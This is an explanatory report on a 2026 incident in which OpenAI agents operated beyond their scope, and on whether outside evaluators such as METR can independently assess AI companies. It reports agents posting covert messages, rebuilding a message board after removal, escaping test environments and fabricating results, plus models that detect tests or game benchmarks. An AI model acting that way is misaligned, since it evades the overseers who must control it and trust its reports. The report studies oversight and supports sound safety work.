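Painter also discussed patterns across the industry and how to anticipate future incidents in his written testimony. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then METR had catalogued 44 such incidents at the major developers, including escapes from test environments and fabricated results.

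Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, was more explicit about what the law should require. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he recommended mandatory embedded evaluations, in which outside assessors have continuing access to a developer while it builds a model and while it uses the model internally. He also wanted stronger monitoring during training, testing and deployment, and he wanted developers to preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

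Hobbhahn thought this was urgent because AI was improving faster than the tools for controlling it. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he cites a task in which Anthropic's Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. He told the senators that leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years.

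Part of Hobbhahn's advice may already be late. Senator Ruben Gallego asked him how soon AI systems would communicate in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret, and he answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that was not entirely English and that they could not fully understand. Developers could train another model to translate, but Hobbhahn called this a "very brittle solution".

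Several senators worried that strict rules would help China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not slow down too. Joni Ernst, a Republican, expected China to carry on if America paused, and Rick Scott, also a Republican, repeatedly stressed the need to stay competitive. Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy.

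Their worry applies more to a pause than to what Hobbhahn proposed. American companies could admit evaluators and monitor their agents while continuing to build models, and Liu reports that Ernst herself wanted stronger safeguards alongside continued development. But competition could make readable reasoning harder to preserve, because if models work better when they reason in their own shorthand, a company that insists on plain English could fall behind.

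### Which degree of loss of control it was

The incident looks like a Deviation on cost. Common Dreams quotes two commentators, Arnold and Llerena, who called the attack "serious and costly", but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face seems to have published a figure. A cost of $1.4 billion would be very high for a break-in that lasted a few days.

Persistence is harder to judge. Stix and colleagues describe Deviations as simple to stop at low or no cost. OpenAI regained control only after it had removed one message board and the agents had built another. Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July, according to TechSpot. The incident therefore seems low in severity but moderately high in persistence, a combination that a graph with one cost estimate for both axes cannot show. "Deviation" is still the best fit of the three, though an imperfect one.

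Apollo's scheme does not class the incident as loss of control proper, but other definitions would. The definition in a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, and Richard Blumenthal includes systems that operate beyond their intended scope or subvert oversight, and these agents did both. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, puts three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, apparently including this one, at Level 2 of its own loss-of-control scale. If legislators used Apollo's taxonomy to decide which incidents companies must report, they could exclude the one that prompted the hearing.

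Stix and colleagues would probably not want that. They say that some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events, and they call for research to identify which ones. There is a good case for including this one, since the agents coordinated in large numbers, hid what they were doing and recovered from the company's first attempt to stop them. These behaviours add little to the harm from a single incident, but they would all matter if the agents were more capable or had more access. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, warned that companies that automate AI research will have groups of agents hundreds of times larger. He is not entirely independent of Hobbhahn, because Apollo chose him as its first mission director.

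The scale also measures an AI system's actions, not its developer's. The technology writer Glyn Moody makes a related complaint in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), where he calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. One of those issues is surely OpenAI's decision to keep training the models after it had found the first message board.

Finally, the taxonomy grades each event separately, so a long series of small events is never graded as anything worse than a series of Deviations. In a letter to OpenAI (reproduced in Capitol Releases, 2026), a senator quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The senator also asks how OpenAI failed to notice its agents posting nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks.

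## Outside assessment of AI companies and the dispute over independence

METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI cooperated. In nearly all outside assessments of AI companies, the company decides who gets access and what they see, and it often has some say over what they publish. In autumn 2026, this led to a public dispute, mostly about METR, over whether an evaluator working under these conditions can be independent.

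### From testing a model to auditing a company

The simplest kind of assessment is a test of one model before its release. In September 2026, METR assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR access to the model and its reasoning for 10 business days. It also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on Anthropic's information and on what it knew about earlier models. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

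Tests of this kind are becoming harder to trust because some models can detect them and behave more safely than they would in normal use. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

An evaluator can also review the developer's own argument that its models are safe. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. A reviewer who sees only the report can find gaps in the argument but can't easily discover what the company left out. *Review of the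 "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

Incident investigators can reconstruct in great detail what AI agents did, but only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. An assessment of a whole company doesn't have to wait for an incident. The evaluator examines the company's most capable models, its monitoring and its internal use of AI, and can repeat the assessment every few months whether or not the company releases anything.

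An audit also measures the company against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as work in which outsiders with secure access to private information verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Painter, Stix and Pistillo are among the dozens of co-authors, so METR's and Apollo's policy leaders broadly share this aim, though they may disagree on some details.

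The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, says outside assessment can complement a company's internal safety processes but can't replace them. It considers such assessment most valuable for models near a capability threshold, and for classified or very specialised subjects where the developer lacks expertise.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried out company-wide assessment in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, a member of its technical staff, ran the process, which took several months, as she mentions in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the procedure:

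1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied private information about the models' abilities, its internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of its progress.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on the industry and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it but had no right to approve it.

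The report is about "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. METR asked whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them highly robust to security measures and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months. The incident at OpenAI in July fits that forecast fairly well, since the agents set up a second message board after the company removed the first.

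METR was frank about the procedure's weaknesses. A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not tell the public, so readers could not know whether a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing an embarrassing draft. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

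Readers probably lose most from the lack of comparisons. A regulator or a large customer would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring. METR explained that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design and its later judgements. A reader commented below METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

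### Two cases for embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not its competitors did the same.

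METR published its own approach to such work in mid-October. Under this approach, a company may redact private information, but METR may tell the public about the redactions and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material. This closes one of the gaps in the Frontier Risk Report, in which METR did not mention some redactions.

The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be experts in testing frontier models and to be independent, which means they cannot own shares in the company. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

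Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) had already warned against moving too quickly to audits. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on an alignment benchmark because it learned in training to game the benchmark. An auditor would therefore have few claims specific enough to check and no good standard for checking them.

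Cotra wants outside investigators to produce evidence first and to publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, which they mostly learn about from public documents because competitors find it hard to share them privately. Scientists outside the industry could also join the discussion about standards. They have less to gain from fast progress than the companies' employees do, so they would probably balance safety and speed differently. Finally, the public could judge the evaluators by their methods and evidence, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

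Apollo Research puts more weight on confidentiality in its case for outside access. A developer may be unable to prove a claim about its model without revealing how it trained the model, so Apollo proposes that an outsider review the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. Apollo also argues that outsiders can build expertise on AI scheming and use it at several companies, which works only if outside review becomes normal across the industry. Hobbhahn went further in the Senate, asking that embedded evaluations be mandatory.

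Cotra and Apollo differ on how much the public should have to take on trust. Apollo's arrangement reveals less, so companies will agree to it more readily. It resembles a financial audit, in which shareholders see the auditor's opinion but not the working papers. Shareholders can accept this partly because accounting has established standards and a careless auditor can face legal penalties. Evaluation of loss-of-control risk doesn't yet have such standards or penalties, so Cotra's argument for publishing evidence is stronger for now.

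Either arrangement also gives companies a new security problem. METR (2026) explained in February that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a code name for it. Attackers still stole a METR access key for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

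### The assessment of Anthropic

METR's first major report under the new arrangement tested whether it could publish enough evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

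METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

Part of the basis for this is public. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The public data alone would support a claim that progress had sped up, but would not give much confidence that its pace had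 doubled.

METR's confidence came mainly from other evidence, most of which the public can't see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, because details of how a company trains its models faster would help competitors do the same. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it was free to share its main conclusions about risk.

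The redactions matter especially because METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Letting other scientists examine the evidence would be most useful in such cases, and the report falls well short of Cotra's ideal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but regretted the redactions, including those to the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He recommended that Congress subpoena the company and read the full report.

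METR's access still allowed it to correct the public record. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the unpublished version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

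In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold on the basis of its forecasts. METR's review may have influenced that decision, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

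### The case against METR's independence

The writer SE Gyges attacked Amodei's plan in September, before METR published any of these findings about Anthropic's August report. Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with "No", arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that it has no powers Anthropic can't take away.

METR itself disclosed that some of its staff have close friends or other strong social connections at AI companies. It works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts company employees. Gyges points out that people would usually see a conflict of interest in an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Curi adds that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation,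 and that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

METR told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR says its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating their models. This explains why conflicts are common, but they can still do harm. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust an assessment, but keeping conflicted staff off it would help more.

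Apollo faces a similar problem. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) supports clear conflict-of-interest policies and modelling AI evaluation on larger, well-established industries.

Critics also object to some evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded research on AI risk. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme that received money from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but that rule doesn't cover such indirect links.

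The alleged biases from effective altruism and social ties would lead to opposite mistakes. People who worry about AI catastrophe might exaggerate the danger, while friends of Anthropic's staff might play it down. METR's record is some evidence against the second, since METR rejected the reasoning in one Anthropic report and concluded that another understated the company's progress. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. This makes it less likely that the staff's conclusions simply reflected their expectations.

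The complaint about size is partly right. METR has told reporters it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges exaggerates in doubting that METR has enough relevant staff to start a poker game, since its website lists 27 technical staff. Two and a half people were enough to investigate one question at one company for eleven weeks. They could not continuously watch several companies that each run thousands of agents, even with help from firms such as Accenture.

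METR has no good answer to the complaint about revocable access. Its agreements in 2026 gave companies different kinds of control:

| Assessment | What METR could examine | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and private information from four companies | Disclosure of its private information, and whether to leave silently |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | The model for 10 business days, and information from Anthropic | Edits to the summary, which METR then had to approve |
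| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Redactions, and whether METR could publish |
| Assessment of Anthropic's progress, November | Internal data and staff interviews over eleven weeks | Redactions of private information, which METR could disclose |

The November terms are better than a veto, but Anthropic can still decide not to invite METR back. A conflict-of-interest policy can't fix this, because the pressure comes from the company's power to end the work. Gyges suggests Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers.

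Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job.

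Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share something they shouldn't. But other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. The three researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An agreement on embedded evaluators would work better if it stated what employees may tell evaluators and protected employees who share that information.

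Gyges is right that METR can't check Anthropic the way a bank supervisor checks a bank, since bank supervisors work for a government with the power to punish. Amodei's comparison was poor. But Painter, testifying to the Senate two weeks later, claimed only the smaller role of giving policymakers reliable facts. METR can do that without the power to stop a company, provided the company keeps giving it access.

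### What would give assessors authority

In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord is voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they have a standard to apply, which is close to the situation Cotra warned about.

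Congress could make assessment compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. This would give assessors the authority that METR lacks, but they would work for the government. Curi reported in September 2026 that few people expected Washington to act soon and the White House preferred the industry to police itself.

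California's Senate Bill 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed that the state attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would give developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm, and therefore a financial reason to admit assessors and keep them. But developers could also look for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would depend on the attorney general's willingness to withdraw approval from organisations that certified too easily.
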